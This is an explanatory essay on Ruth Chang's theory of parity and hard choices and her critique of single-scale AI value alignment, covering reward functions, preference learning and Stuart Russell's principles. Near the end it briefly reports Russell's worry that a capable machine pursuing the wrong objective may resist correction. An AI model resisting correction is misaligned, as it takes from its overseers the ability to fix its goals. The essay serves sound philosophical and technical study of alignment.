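# Ruth Chang's critique of single-scale AI value alignment

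## Parity: when neither option is better and they are not equal

Ruth Chang, a philosopher and Professor of Jurisprudence at the University of Oxford, argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this relation parity, or being "on a par", and she calls a choice between such options a hard choice, even if it is only a choice of dessert. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she applies this theory to value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values, because she thinks current systems leave no room for parity.

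Chang rejects trichotomy, the assumption that if two options are comparable, then one is better, or the other is, or they are equally good. Such comparisons are always made in some respect, which Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls the "covering consideration". For example, Mozart might be better than Michelangelo with respect to creativity, but he is not simply better.

Decision theory makes a matching assumption about preferences, the axiom of completeness, which says that for any two options, a rational agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) discusses this axiom alongside Chang's theory. A utility function then gives each option a single real number, higher for options the agent prefers and the same for options between which the agent is indifferent. Given any two real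 numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so every pair of options is ordered or tied. A ranking in which some pair is neither ordered nor tied is incomplete, and no function of this kind can represent it. Parity is one of several competing explanations of why a ranking might be incomplete.

### The small-improvement argument

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, uses desserts to make the main argument against trichotomy. She asks the reader to taste apple pie (A), lemon sorbet (B) and apple pie with whipped cream (A+), and to compare them only by which tastes better to the reader at that moment.

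1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream tastes better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with cream does not taste better than the sorbet.
4. So the pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty. If they were, one could stand in for the other in any comparison. Put the sorbet in place of the plain pie in premise 2, and the pie with cream tastes better than the sorbet, which contradicts premise 3.
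5. So the pie is not better than the sorbet, not worse, and not equally good.

Premise 2 is easy to secure, because if one dollop is too little to notice, we can add another and some cinnamon. The argument depends mainly on Premise 3. The cream is a real improvement, yet a warm, sweet dessert with cream may still not be better than a cold, tart one. Chang cites experimental work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people make such judgments. The argument predates her theory. She traces it to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz later used it to argue that some options are incomparable.

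No utility function can satisfy all three premises. Suppose the pie and the sorbet both score 10 and the pie with cream scores 11. Then the pie with cream is better than the sorbet, which contradicts premise 3. Raising the sorbet's score to 11 would satisfy premise 3, but the sorbet would then be better than the plain pie, which contradicts premise 1. In general, premise 1 requires u(A) = u(B) and premise 2 requires u(A+) > u(A), so u(A+) > u(B), which contradicts premise 3.

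### Comparable without a common scale

The argument so far shows only that none of the three relations holds between the options. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them and reasons cannot settle the choice. Chang agrees that none of the three relations holds, but Raz's conclusion follows only if trichotomy is true, and she rejects trichotomy. She needs a second argument to show that some of these options are comparable.

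Chang's chaining argument concludes that two items can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative. Suppose also that a row of sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to the dreadful "Talentlessi", each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with each sculptor back up the row, including Michelangelo. She restricts this principle to cases where one respect can make up for another. If one person's gain in welfare cannot make up for another's loss, the outcomes (10, 9) and (9, 10) may be incomparable, yet a small improvement of the second to (10, 10) makes it better than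 the first.

This is the less secure half of her case. Step-by-step reasoning of the same form can "prove" that one grain of sand is a heap, because "heap" is vague. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that the chaining argument similarly relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang had anticipated this objection and replied that comparability, unlike baldness, does not come in degrees, but she conceded that this might not be decisive.

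Chang explains parity in terms of differences in value. When one option is better, the difference favours it. When two are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is not zero, but it favours neither. Chang thinks this can happen when two options have very different qualities yet are "in the same neighborhood" of value overall, like an original but undeveloped student essay and a solid but derivative one that both earn a B. Unlike equality, parity is not transitive. For example, pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie.

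Parity does not depend on the lack of a common unit. Chang calls options incommensurable when no common unit measures the value of both, but choosing between such options can still be easy. A lifetime's achievement is obviously better than a slice of pie, even though no unit can express how many times better it is.

Giving up units is not enough to allow for parity. On an ordinal scale the numbers show only order, so 10, 10 and 11 could be replaced with 1, 1 and 500, and the pie with cream would still rank above the sorbet. Chang's critique therefore applies to a ranked list with ties as much as to a precise measurement of value. The word "incommensurable" can cause confusion here because many philosophers use it more broadly. The editors' introduction to Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022) applies it to every failure of the three ordinary relations, whatever the explanation.

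### Do we simply not know which is better?

A sceptic can accept that neither dessert seems better and that they don't seem equal, but argue that one is better or they are equal, and we just cannot tell which. Chang first replies that people have authority over their own tastes, so once you have tried both desserts, you are not missing a fact about which tastes better to you. She extends this reply to pain, such as the choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache.

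Careers and public policies are harder cases because nobody has that authority over them. Chang imagines a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers, Aye and Bea, have written, taken advice from around the world and discussed it all thoroughly. Its members may conclude that neither philosopher has shown more talent than the other. Chang says they have positive evidence for that conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one is more talented. A sceptic who thinks they are wrong must then explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly.

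Chang also has a version of the argument that does not depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Assume that one extra dollar of salary cannot change a legal career from worse than a philosophical one to better. The legal career is better if it pays enough and worse if it pays too little, so at some salary in between it is neither. Suppose the two careers are equally good at that salary. Then fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar increase would change it from worse to better. That contradicts the assumption, so the careers are not equally good at that salary.

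The taste case is the strongest of these. One case is enough to refute trichotomy as a universal claim, but it doesn't show that parity is common. Chang acknowledges that a sceptic might accept parity between desserts but deny it between careers, life paths and distributions of wealth. Her answer relies on the dollar assumption and on trusting considered judgment, and a determined sceptic can reject both.

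### Are hard cases vague cases?

Because the argument proceeds dollar by dollar, one might also suspect that "better" is simply vague. Chang says most writers on the subject prefer this explanation to hers. Its leading defender is John Broome, who opens his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's volume by comparing a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The first colours in the range are definitely redder than the orange and the last definitely are not, with borderline cases between. Broome thinks hard comparisons of value are borderline in the same way. On a standard theory of vagueness, "better" can be made precise in different ways, and it is unsettled which to adopt. Trichotomy holds on all of them, because each makes one option better or the two equal.

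Broome once backed this with the general principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. That would rule out any fourth relation wherever there is vagueness. He now accepts that the principle has exceptions, which he credits Luke Elson with finding. In Elson's example, he likes to holiday in large countries and cares about nothing else. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely is not, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and therefore definitely large, but also that China is definitely better than France, which means France is definitely not large. Broome still regards the underlying thought as grounds for suspicion, but he rests his case on the claim that vagueness gives the best account of how to choose.

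In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), Chang makes two replies. The first is that stipulation settles vague cases but not hard ones. Suppose Jack and Jill must sort a man with thinning hair as bald or not bald. They may decide by tossing a coin, and if their answers differ, they have no real dispute. If they must say whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, the question is still open to argument after a coin toss. A defender of vagueness could say that evaluative words are vague in a special way that always leaves room for argument. Chang answers that vagueness would then add nothing to the explanation.

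Chang's second reply concerns choices made in sequence. A woman chooses interior design over banking, and is then offered the same banking job without its year-end bonus. She takes it, and ends up with a worse job than the one she turned down. On the vagueness view she has made a mistake, because no single way of making "better" precise supports both choices. Chang thinks the woman may have done nothing irrational, because people change direction in life, sometimes at a loss, and hard choices allow them to do so. This reply will not persuade anyone who starts from the opposite intuition. Andersson and Herlitz list the same pattern, which they call dynamic inconsistency, among the biggest problems that incomplete rankings pose for decision theory. Chang's reply about stipulation is better, since it does not require her opponent to accept a loss as harmless.

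### The case for full comparability

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) raise a more recent challenge, based on the logic of language, in *The case for comparability*. They argue that for every comparative expression, including "better", if x and y are both the sort of thing that can be F to some degree, then x is at least as F as y, or y is at least as F as x. They present this rule as a companion to others that almost nobody disputes, such as the one that lets us infer that John is "glofer" than Fred if John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, even if we don't know what "glof" means. They argue that we also need the rule of comparability to explain inferences that seem plainly valid.

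If Dorr and colleagues are right, the premises of the small-improvement argument cannot all be true, whatever a taster reports. They classify Chang as a believer in incomparability, but only in a technical sense, because they call two things incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other, which is true of any pair on a par. They deny the cases that she takes as her evidence, so the disagreement is not about terminology.

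The dispute continues in Carlson and Risberg's *In defense of value incomparability* (2025), which answers a group of arguments by Dorr and colleagues that start from the principle that anything good is better than anything not good. In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues draw further controversial conclusions from comparability and grant that opponents may treat those conclusions as reasons to reject it. Much depends on whether a general rule about comparative words is more certain than the judgment about pie and sorbet. Chang replies to the general rule that trichotomy fits lengths and weights, but that extending it to values, which differ in quality as well as amount, needs a separate defence. An appeal to the logic of all comparatives attempts to provide that defence, so her reply does not refute it.

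### Commitment, drifting and the coin

Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from the facts, from reasons that a person creates by an act of will. When the given reasons for two options are on a par, a person can commit to some feature of one option and so create a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between law and philosophy might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Another person with the same options might commit to the financial security of law. Unlike a promise, a commitment needs no one else to accept it, and the person can undo it a moment later. Given reasons limit this power, so no one can create a good reason to commit murder by an act of will.

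The alternative is drifting, which means choosing one of the options without standing behind it, perhaps because it is the easiest path or will please one's parents. "Law schools are populated with drifters," Chang remarks, but she counts drifting as a rational response too. She pairs each relation of value with a way of choosing:

| How the options relate | The difference in value | Fitting response |
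|---|---|---|
| One is better | Favours that option | Choose it |
| Equally good | Zero | Pick either, by coin if you like |
| On a par | Not zero, favours neither | Commit or drift |
| Incomparable | None, not even zero | Plump for one, without guidance from reason |

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang claims that when options are on a par, it is "never intrinsically permissible" to flip a coin between them. "Intrinsically" means going only by how the options relate, so a tight deadline could still justify a toss. By contrast, she says a coin flip is always allowed in cases of uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness. Choosing under uncertainty, for instance, is like choosing between two black boxes.

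The contrast between uncertainty and parity is too neat. Uncertainty permits tossing a coin only if nothing favours one box, and a person who knows that the left box holds the prize nine times in ten should take the left. Drifting raises a more serious objection. If a graduate may rationally enter law because it is the path of least resistance, when another choice would be equally rational, it is hard to see what would be wrong with tossing a coin. Chang could reply that a drifter still acts on some consideration in the option's favour, whereas a coin toss provides no such consideration. But a diner can toss the coin, see heads, and eat the sorbet because it is refreshing. The sorting game with Jack and Jill does not support the claim either, since it concerns whether a coin toss can show which option is better, and a diner can toss a coin without believing that it shows this.

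It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people who toss a coin because they think the options are equally good are wrong about how the options compare. There may also be moral reasons against leaving particular choices to chance. The Uehiro Centre's *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox and is ethics a waste of time* (2018), a sympathetic reading of Chang, recommends deliberating hard and choosing actively as a way to acknowledge what is at stake, such as the relief of suffering or parents' rights over a child's treatment. That is a good reason not to toss a coin over medical treatment but a poor reason not to toss one over dessert, and Chang's claim covers both kinds of choice.

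A person can accept parity without accepting Chang's thesis about commitment. Chang argued for parity in 2002 but left open how a choice between such options could be justified. Her later case for commitment needs separate premises about the will. One is that willing something to be a reason presupposes that one can succeed, much as stipulating the meaning of a word does. A critic can reply that presupposing success does not guarantee it, and that "commitment" may describe only a firm decision between two permissible options. Other accounts of parity do not appeal to the will. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's model, which Andersson and Herlitz summarise, two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other.

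## Chang's case against current AI design, and what she would build instead

Chang gradually arrived at a proposal for AI that draws on both halves of her theory. She uses parity to argue that machines should be able to report a hard choice, and commitment to argue that they should wait while a person resolves it.

### From a warning to a design, 2021–2026

In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, a New Statesman essay, Chang (2021) named three features of human values that she thought AI leaves out: values have no common scale, options can be on a par, and people create some of their values as they choose. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had treated alignment as a problem of uncertainty about what people value, but Chang replied that even complete knowledge of our values might not fit into an algorithm. She hoped that philosophers and computer scientists would redesign AI together.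 If they failed, she recommended using AI as an enhanced calculator that makes none of our decisions.

By the time of *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang thought it was too late for that restriction. She notes that algorithms already choose the news people read and decide whether they qualify for a mortgage, and she doubts that any government could confine AI to an advisory role worldwide. She therefore set out to make decision-making machines safer by having them recognise hard choices. Goodman had argued that hard choices put a "hard limit" on such machines, but Chang treats them as a reason to redesign the machines.

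At an Oxford colloquium in February 2025, Chang described two "fundamental mistakes about human values", according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. One is using non-evaluative stand-ins for values, which she had not mentioned in the 2021 essay, and the other is neglecting hard choices. She no longer listed the lack of a common scale as a separate charge, and her case is stronger without it, because even a ranking without units can exclude parity.

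A year later she told Cherwell that on the present course "we are definitely going to get AI misalignment". She also called her own work "a very small part" of the problem and said that the redesign would be expensive but possible. She claims that machines must recognise hard choices to be aligned, but she does not claim that this would be enough.

Chang gives the fullest account of both charges in *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), an unpublished workshop draft that may have changed since.

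### Values proxy

Chang's first criticism is that designers often want something evaluative, such as the best candidate for a job, but give the machine something non-evaluative to look for. This assumes that we can achieve an evaluative goal across many circumstances by pursuing a non-evaluative stand-in, an assumption Chang calls "values proxy."

Her main example, taken from Reuters, is an Amazon recruiting tool that looked for applicants who resembled the company's successful employees. Most of those employees were men, so the tool marked down CVs that mentioned, for instance, captaining a women's chess club. In the draft she adds an American algorithm for finding the patients with the greatest medical needs, which predicted what each patient's care would cost. Black patients tended to receive less care unless they were much sicker, so their costs could be low even when they were seriously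 ill, and the algorithm missed more than half of the Black patients it should have picked out.

The failure of these two stand-ins doesn't show that every stand-in must fail. Chang's general argument is that what matters changes with the circumstances, so a fixed stand-in will eventually stop matching the value it represents. Laitinen and Sahlgren support her in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), noting that differences in plain facts often don't match differences in value. A tenth car adds far less to a person's life than the first did, and a lie that would usually be wrong may be good play in a bluffing game. They conclude that machines need information about value as well as plain facts.

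That conclusion is weaker than Chang's. Laitinen and Sahlgren also hold that two cases alike in all their facts must be alike in value, so some pattern in the facts, however complicated, corresponds to the value. Chang concedes in the draft that a future AI might in principle track such a pattern, though she thinks this is a long way off. Her first charge is therefore best read as a claim about the stand-ins that designers can actually find.

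This charge does not depend on parity, because someone who thinks every pair of applicants is either ranked or tied can still consider resemblance to current staff a poor test of merit.

### Trichotomy about trade-offs

Chang's second criticism is about how machines combine several aims. An employer wants someone productive, reliable and morally good, but one applicant is rarely the best on all three. According to Chang, designers usually either use a single proxy for all the qualities, as Amazon did, or give each quality a weight and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable.

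In the draft, Chang first objects that weights chosen to suit a small sample of cases may give bad results in new ones, since the importance of productivity varies from case to case. A believer in trichotomy could agree with that. Her deeper objection is that weights turn each applicant into a single total, which leaves no room for parity. The machine can only recommend the first applicant, recommend the second, or suggest a coin toss, and she thinks all three answers are wrong if the two are on a par.

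Chang thinks more information would not help with hard choices. In *Making hard choices*, an October 2026 interview in New Philosopher, she imagines a god or an AI that knows every detail of someone's possible lives as a lumberjack and as a journalist. She thinks it would still find the choice hard, because the difficulty comes from how the two lives compare, not from a lack of information.

This is the charge that depends on parity, although the weaker premise that some rankings are incomplete would support much of it. Any system that must rank or tie every pair of options misrepresents an incomplete ranking, whatever explains the gaps. Chang says in the draft that readers who accept incomplete rankings but reject parity could still use her framework, but would find it difficult to explain why people should respond to a gap by committing or drifting.

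### Does ignoring hard choices guarantee misalignment?

If some options are on a par, a machine that can only rank options or treat them as equal will get those comparisons wrong. Whether that makes it misaligned depends on what alignment requires. In the draft, Chang defines alignment as agreement with our best-considered judgments of value, both in a machine's outputs and in its internal processes. By that definition, a single false comparison makes the machine misaligned, even one as trivial as ranking sorbet above pie. If alignment instead means never making a choice people have good reason to reject, misalignment does not follow, because either of two options on a par is a reasonable choice. Chang told New Philosopher that "in genuine hard choices there is no wrong choice".

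The errors need not spread to easy cases either. By a mathematical theorem, we can always fill the gaps in an incomplete ranking without reversing any of its verdicts. In the dessert example, the only clear verdict is that pie with cream is better than plain pie. A machine that ranks pie with cream first, sorbet second and plain pie third keeps that verdict and adds two false ones, both about hard choices.

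Cherwell's interviewer raised a similar objection, suggesting that such an AI would decide badly only in hard cases. Chang answered with an analogy to well-meaning parents, who may want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular person or move to a particular city. None of these need be a bad choice, but a child who always goes along with her parents gives up some of her rational agency and becomes the person they want her to be. In her view, letting an AI take the parents' place would be worse.

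The analogy explains how someone can lose out without getting a bad option. It works best for careers and relationships, where people have a strong claim to decide for themselves. It works less well for bail or a mortgage, because the applicant was never going to make that decision, and hardly at all for a choice between two routes across town. For those cases, Chang has a better argument based on scale. Suppose thousands of firms use one hiring system that always puts productivity ahead of teamwork. Each decision may be defensible, but the system has made the same choice for every firm, when some might have chosen differently.

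### Evaluative inputs, small models and a fourth output

Chang would first change the inputs. A "value-based" machine would work from evaluative facts, such as that an applicant is productive, instead of facts such as where the applicant went to school. In the draft she suggests getting these evaluative facts from expert judgments, or inferring them from evidence such as social media posts about a person's working habits. She argues that the second method does not bring values proxy back, because the posts only help to establish the evaluative fact that the machine then uses in its calculations. But a bad inference from posts to productivity would distort the ranking just as a bad proxy does, so this solution moves part of the problem to an earlier stage.

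Chang also proposes that the models be small, with a separate one for each normative problem, meaning a set of choices in which the same things matter. A factory and a philosophy department would need different hiring models because they look for different qualities. Two tasks could share a model if the same values governed both.

Each model would have four possible outputs: choose the first option, choose the second, flip a coin, or "hard choice". Laitinen and Sahlgren think the fourth would take a lot of data to learn. Because parity is not transitive, they argue, training data would have to record it for pairs of items rather than for each item, and a hundred applicants form 4,950 pairs.

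A machine can avoid this burden by scoring each applicant twice, once with more weight on productivity and once with more weight on teamwork, and counting one applicant as better than another only if both scores are higher. If one applicant scores 10 and 8 and a second scores 8 and 10, neither is better. Raising the first applicant's scores to 10.5 and 8.5 makes him better than he was, but still not better than the second. For all hundred applicants, two hundred scores are enough to produce this non-transitive pattern. Anyone who accepts the verdicts about pie and sorbet has to represent the pattern somehow, whether or not they accept Chang's theory. Finding the right weightings would still take a good deal of human judgment.

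### A hiring committee's hard choice

In the draft, Chang gives the example of a widget factory that uses a model to find the best candidate for a job. The model ranks applicants by productivity, creative teamwork and loyalty, and two come out on top. Arun is highly productive but poor at solving problems and working with others. Bing is less productive but a creative problem-solver and an excellent colleague. The two are on a par for loyalty.

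1. The model labels the pair a hard choice, stops, and sends the hiring committee the details of both applicants.
2. The committee discusses them and commits to productivity on behalf of the firm.
3. It reports this to the model, which makes the smallest increase in the importance of productivity that puts Arun ahead, while keeping the rankings it has already delivered.
4. The model applies the new setting to later applicants. The firm can change it again, for example after five years of high output and low morale.

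The committee might drift instead, choosing Arun for his merits without standing behind productivity. The model would then record that Arun got the job but continue to treat the pair as a hard choice.

Now suppose that the committee never commits, but deceives the model into registering a commitment to productivity. Later comparisons go wrong in both directions:

| Applicants | By the committee's actual values | After the false update |
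|---|---|---|
| Arun and Bing | Hard choice | Arun is better |
| Charlie and Delicia | Hard choice | Charlie, slightly more productive, is better |
| Ebo and Frances | Ebo is better | Hard choice, because Frances is slightly more productive |

Chang thinks the same would happen if the model correctly predicted what the committee would commit to and updated itself before anyone had made the commitment. On her theory, the commitment creates the extra value, so Arun is not the better candidate until someone makes it. Cheng reports that Chang told the colloquium that machines can predict our commitments but can never make them for us.

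This argument depends on Chang's theory of commitment as well as on parity. If committing is only a firm decision between two acceptable options, then a machine that predicts perfectly makes the right decision too early. In a note to the draft, Chang gives another reason for waiting, which is that people should be in charge of how their own values develop. That reason is easier to accept, since a committee may object to a machine making its decisions even when the machine guesses them correctly.

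The updates also make the results depend on the order of cases. Charlie is ranked above Delicia only if the committee has already dealt with Arun and Bing. Chang welcomes this because she thinks human values change as people commit. It is harder to accept in criminal sentencing, another use she discusses, where two defendants with identical records could receive different recommendations because of a case decided between theirs.

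### Waiting for a human

A machine that stops at every hard choice will often be slow. Chang replies in the draft that the more hard choices a field contains, the less suitable it is for AI. She also suggests that designers might let machines skip hard choices that make little difference to the result. This is sensible, but it means some of the misalignment she considers certain is not worth preventing. Neither reply helps when there is no time to wait, and Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that keeping a human in the loop is not always feasible.

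Laitinen and Sahlgren raise a different difficulty, which is that robots cannot commit because they have no will with which to create reasons. They also doubt that people can easily commit on a robot's behalf. If designers program a robot always to prefer one option to another, the robot no longer treats that choice as hard, but new hard choices appear when someone slightly improves the rejected option. The designers may also lack the authority to commit in advance, just as nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting. Users could commit, but only if the robot stops to consult them, as when a delivery robot phones its owner.

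Chang proposes this kind of consultation and accepts that her machines would not be fully autonomous. She also expects the new hard choices, since the model is supposed to refer them to people as they arise. The disagreement is over whether the consultation is worth the trouble. Laitinen and Sahlgren consider a simpler policy in which the robot recognises that both options are good enough, flips a coin and carries on. That would still avoid inventing a precise ranking. Chang's only objection in principle is that nobody should settle a hard choice by coin toss, and this claim is one of the weaker parts of her theory.

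### The Parity Model

Chang and Nick Hawes, director of the Oxford Robotics Institute, lead a project to build the decision model behind these proposals. The UK AI Security Institute, which lists the project in *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, received more than 300 applications and awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 for 12 months of work. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Hawes describes the aim as "decision-support AI that can understand hard choices".

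The logician Kit Fine supplies the mathematics. According to Chang's draft, his basic idea is to represent the approximate difference in value between two things, rather than the value of each. An exact difference would bring trichotomy back, because a real number is positive, negative or zero, but an approximate difference need not do so. As a rough illustration, a difference known only as the range from −2 to 3 does not count as any of these.

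The rest of the team includes the engineer Luigi Bonassi and Sian Gooding of Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*. They are working with simplified "toy" models. One strand of the work deals with recruitment, and another uses a language model in a prototype app that identifies whether a user's choice is hard, goes through the values at stake and invites the user to commit. Chang is also involved in a separate, early-stage project on hard choices for senior military commanders, which Goodman leads and Russell has joined.

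As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published results, and Fine's model seems to exist only as a manuscript. Nobody has publicly shown that a machine built this way can distinguish hard choices from easy ones, even in a simplified hiring problem.

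## Reward functions, utilities and learned preferences, including Stuart Russell's

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward is normally a single number. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of one number received over time. Chang's criticism about trade-offs directly challenges this hypothesis.

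### When one reward can express a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything an agent observes and does. Because the world involves chance, the preferences also cover gambles between histories. They prove that a reward function can represent these preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

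1. **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity.** An agent that ranks an apple at least as high as a banana, and a banana at least as high as chocolate, ranks the apple at least as high as the chocolate.
3. **Independence.** An agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
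4. **Continuity.** If the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
5. **Temporal indifference.** Adding the same experience to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

The first four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone rather than on the whole history.

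Parity violates the first axiom, completeness. Bowling and colleagues note that being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana differs from having no preference at all, and they cite Chang on comparing justice with mercy. They also mention that the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. Their theorem shows that anyone who states a goal as a reward function has already ruled parity out, but since it assumes completeness, it is not an argument against parity.

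In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) use Chang's work to make this point to their own field, and urge researchers to consider other ways of stating goals. They hold that completeness excludes both incomparable and incommensurable values. In Chang's terms, it excludes only incomparable values, because a complete ranking doesn't need a common unit. Producing a common unit requires the other axioms as well.

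A single reward also fails for goals that have nothing to do with parity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give three kinds of example:

- An agent might have several rewards and aim to make the lowest of them as high as possible. Skalse and Abate prove that one reward can replace several only if the goal amounts to a fixed weighted sum, which this one almost never does.
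- A cautious agent might prefer a certain reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. The standard formulas for caution cannot be rewritten as a reward for each step.
- A robot might have instructions always to be *able* to return to its starting point. This concerns what the robot could do, not what it does. A reward can capture the instruction in one known environment, but no reward does so in every environment.

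Skalse and Abate define goals with several rewards as complete rankings, so someone who accepts trichotomy can also accept their result about weighted sums. They also point to specialised reinforcement learning methods that can learn many of these tasks, so machine learning is not limited to what a single reward can express.

In these results, the standard is that the reward must correctly rank every way of behaving, including the bad ones. It is much easier to find a reward that only ranks the desired behaviour highest. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does this simply, with a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the desired action and −1 whenever it does anything else.

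### Goodman's "hard limit"

Goodman argues that parity limits what AI as a whole can do. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number, and such numbers cannot represent parity. Goodman concludes that we should reject the reward hypothesis whenever we face a hard choice, and that AI cannot resolve such choices. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has said he aims to "solve intelligence" and then use it "to solve everything else". Goodman holds that we can know without any experiment that this will fail for hard choices.

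The first conclusion follows if parity exists, but the second is too broad. Suppose designers want a machine to answer "hard choice" whenever two options are on a par. They can reward this behaviour with +1 for the right answer and −1 for any other. The reward ranks the machine's answers, which are right or wrong, without ranking the pie against the sorbet. People would still have to supply examples of hard choices, but the machine would be maximising a single number throughout. Goodman's argument therefore establishes a limit on objectives that score the options themselves, and Chang's own proposal depends on machines being able to avoid that limit.

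Goodman's further claim, that only people should *resolve* hard choices, depends on Chang's theory of commitment. His main example is fairness in a hiring algorithm. He cites a survey that lists more than twenty definitions of fairness, including equal error rates for men and women and equal chances of a positive result. He also cites a proof that three attractive conditions on fair predictions generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman infers that some of these definitions are on a par and that people therefore have to commit to one.

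The inference has a gap, because two conditions can conflict even if one is better than the other. Similarly, two desserts are not necessarily on a par just because a diner can afford only one. Goodman also argues that reasonable people will always disagree about the concept of fairness. This is a better reason to leave the decision to people, and someone who rejects parity could accept it.

### Fitting a reward to people's choices

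Designers often infer a reward from people's choices instead of writing it by hand. Developers of chatbots, for example, ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward to the responses, and train the chatbot to score highly on it. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

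The chance is 50% if the rewards are equal, about 73% if they differ by 1, and about 90% if they differ by 2.2. Goodman describes an equivalent rule, in which "noisily rational" people usually choose what they value more but make mistakes, especially when the difference in value is small.

In the dessert example from the small-improvement argument, suppose people choose equally often between plain pie (A) and sorbet (B), and between pie with cream (A+) and sorbet, but choose pie with cream over plain pie 90% of the time. No set of rewards in the model fits these figures. The two even splits require all three rewards to be equal, but the preference for cream requires the reward for A+ to be 2.2 higher than the reward for A.

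Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, produces a compromise. If each pair has been compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.58 for pie with cream, 0 for sorbet and −0.58 for plain pie.

| Choice | Observed | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pie with cream over plain pie | 90% | 76% |
| Pie with cream over sorbet | 50% | 64% |
| Sorbet over plain pie | 50% | 64% |

The fitted model ranks pie with cream first, then sorbet, then plain pie. It understates people's preference for pie with cream over plain pie, and it adds two preferences they did not show, for pie with cream over sorbet and for sorbet over plain pie. A system that simply maximises this reward will always serve pie with cream instead of sorbet, although people chose the sorbet half the time.

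With a hundred comparisons of each pair, a statistician could easily see that the model fits badly. A bad fit, however, does not show that the desserts are on a par. A believer in trichotomy can explain the same data by supposing that people always have complete preferences, but that their preferences vary with their mood:

| Ranking at the moment of choice | Share of occasions |
|---|---|
| Pie with cream, plain pie, sorbet | 45% |
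| Plain pie, pie with cream, sorbet | 5% |
| Sorbet, pie with cream, plain pie | 45% |
| Sorbet, plain pie, pie with cream | 5% |

These rankings reproduce the observed choices exactly. The Bradley-Terry model does not fit the pattern because it treats the random variation in each option's appeal as independent. Here the variation is correlated, since a mood for something warm raises the appeal of both pies. Data pooled from many people, half of whom prefer pie and half sorbet, would show the same pattern.

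Choices alone therefore cannot prove parity. Chang's case has to rest on people's considered judgments about how the options compare, and on her arguments that these judgments are not mistaken. Whichever explanation is right, the example still supports a narrower criticism of preference learning, which is that the usual model can produce a ranking that has no basis in anyone's choices.

### Russell's three principles

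Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also thinks that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. His reason is that we can seldom state our objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine that pursues the wrong one may resist correction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

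1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" and "behaviour" broadly. In *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022), he describes preferences as rankings of gambles over complete futures. Behaviour includes commands, requests and inaction as well as choices.

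Russell expresses these principles mathematically as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which he now calls an "assistance game". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the human might have and updates these probabilities as the human acts. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. In an assistance game, the human can also adapt to the robot, for instance by choosing an action because it will teach the robot something.

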